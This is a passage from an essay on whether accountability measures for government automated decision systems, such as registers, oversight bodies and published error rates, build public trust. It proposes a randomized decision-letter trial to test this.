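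One proposal would create an independent body with legal powers across government. It would review the most consequential systems, check agencies' impact assessments, keep a public register, publish its findings, and recommend that agencies correct, pause or stop harmful uses. Outside checks would probably make agencies more trustworthy, since outside lawyers noticed the Australian cancellations after two agencies had missed them. It is less certain that such checks would also raise public confidence, because an effective watchdog would keep finding and publishing faults.

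The public should sometimes withhold its confidence, because distrust can protect people from a bad system. If more of the people Michigan accused of fraud had doubted the agency's findings and appealed, many of them might have kept their money. Das and colleagues warn that registers can create the appearance of accountability, which may steady public trust for a while and then erode it.

Distrust often spreads to agencies that haven't earned it. Someone who has read about Robodebt might not claim a benefit that a properly working system would have paid, and nobody would record this as an error.

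The most defensible position is to treat public confidence as a by-product rather than a goal, as long as agencies publish enough for people to withhold confidence when they should. An agency's policy should therefore require publication regardless of how the agency expects the public to react. For each outcome that software decides or influences, the agency should publish the legal authority, what officials do, the latest error rates, and any faults it has found and its response. Each entry should give a date and the responsible office, so that readers can tell when the agency has stopped updating it.

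### How far the 2018 claim holds

Stats NZ was probably right that people care about some of the things an accountable agency does, since clear reasons and a real chance to respond seem to make decisions feel fairer. But these findings are about how an agency treats someone in a particular case. They don't show that accountability "at an organisational level" is key to keeping public confidence.

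The evidence on visibility is fairly good, and most of it counts against the claim. Even an accountable agency may not disclose on its website that it automates decisions, and most people are unlikely to look.

There is least evidence on whether people become more confident in an organisation when they learn that it is accountable. In March 2026 the British government evaluated the effect of its transparency records on public trust, but its progress page, *Working in the open*, gives no results. The page describes the evaluation as an analysis of published records, which by itself could show how clear the records are but not whether anyone trusts the government more after reading them.

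A department could use its decision letters to test whether publication affects public confidence. Half of the letters, chosen at random, would include a sentence naming the official responsible for the system and linking to the department's policy and latest error rates. A few weeks later, the department would ask recipients of both versions how much they trusted the department.

The trial wouldn't have to be very large. The number of people needed in each group is roughly 16 × (*s*/*d*)², where *s* is the standard deviation of people's answers and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The standard deviation in the British experiment was about 1.4 points, so the department would need replies from about 780 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points.

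The department should also recheck the decisions and compare how many people who received a wrong decision challenged it. Wrong decisions may be rare, so this comparison could need many more letters. It would be worth the cost, because a sentence that raised trust but discouraged people from appealing wrong decisions would do more harm than good.
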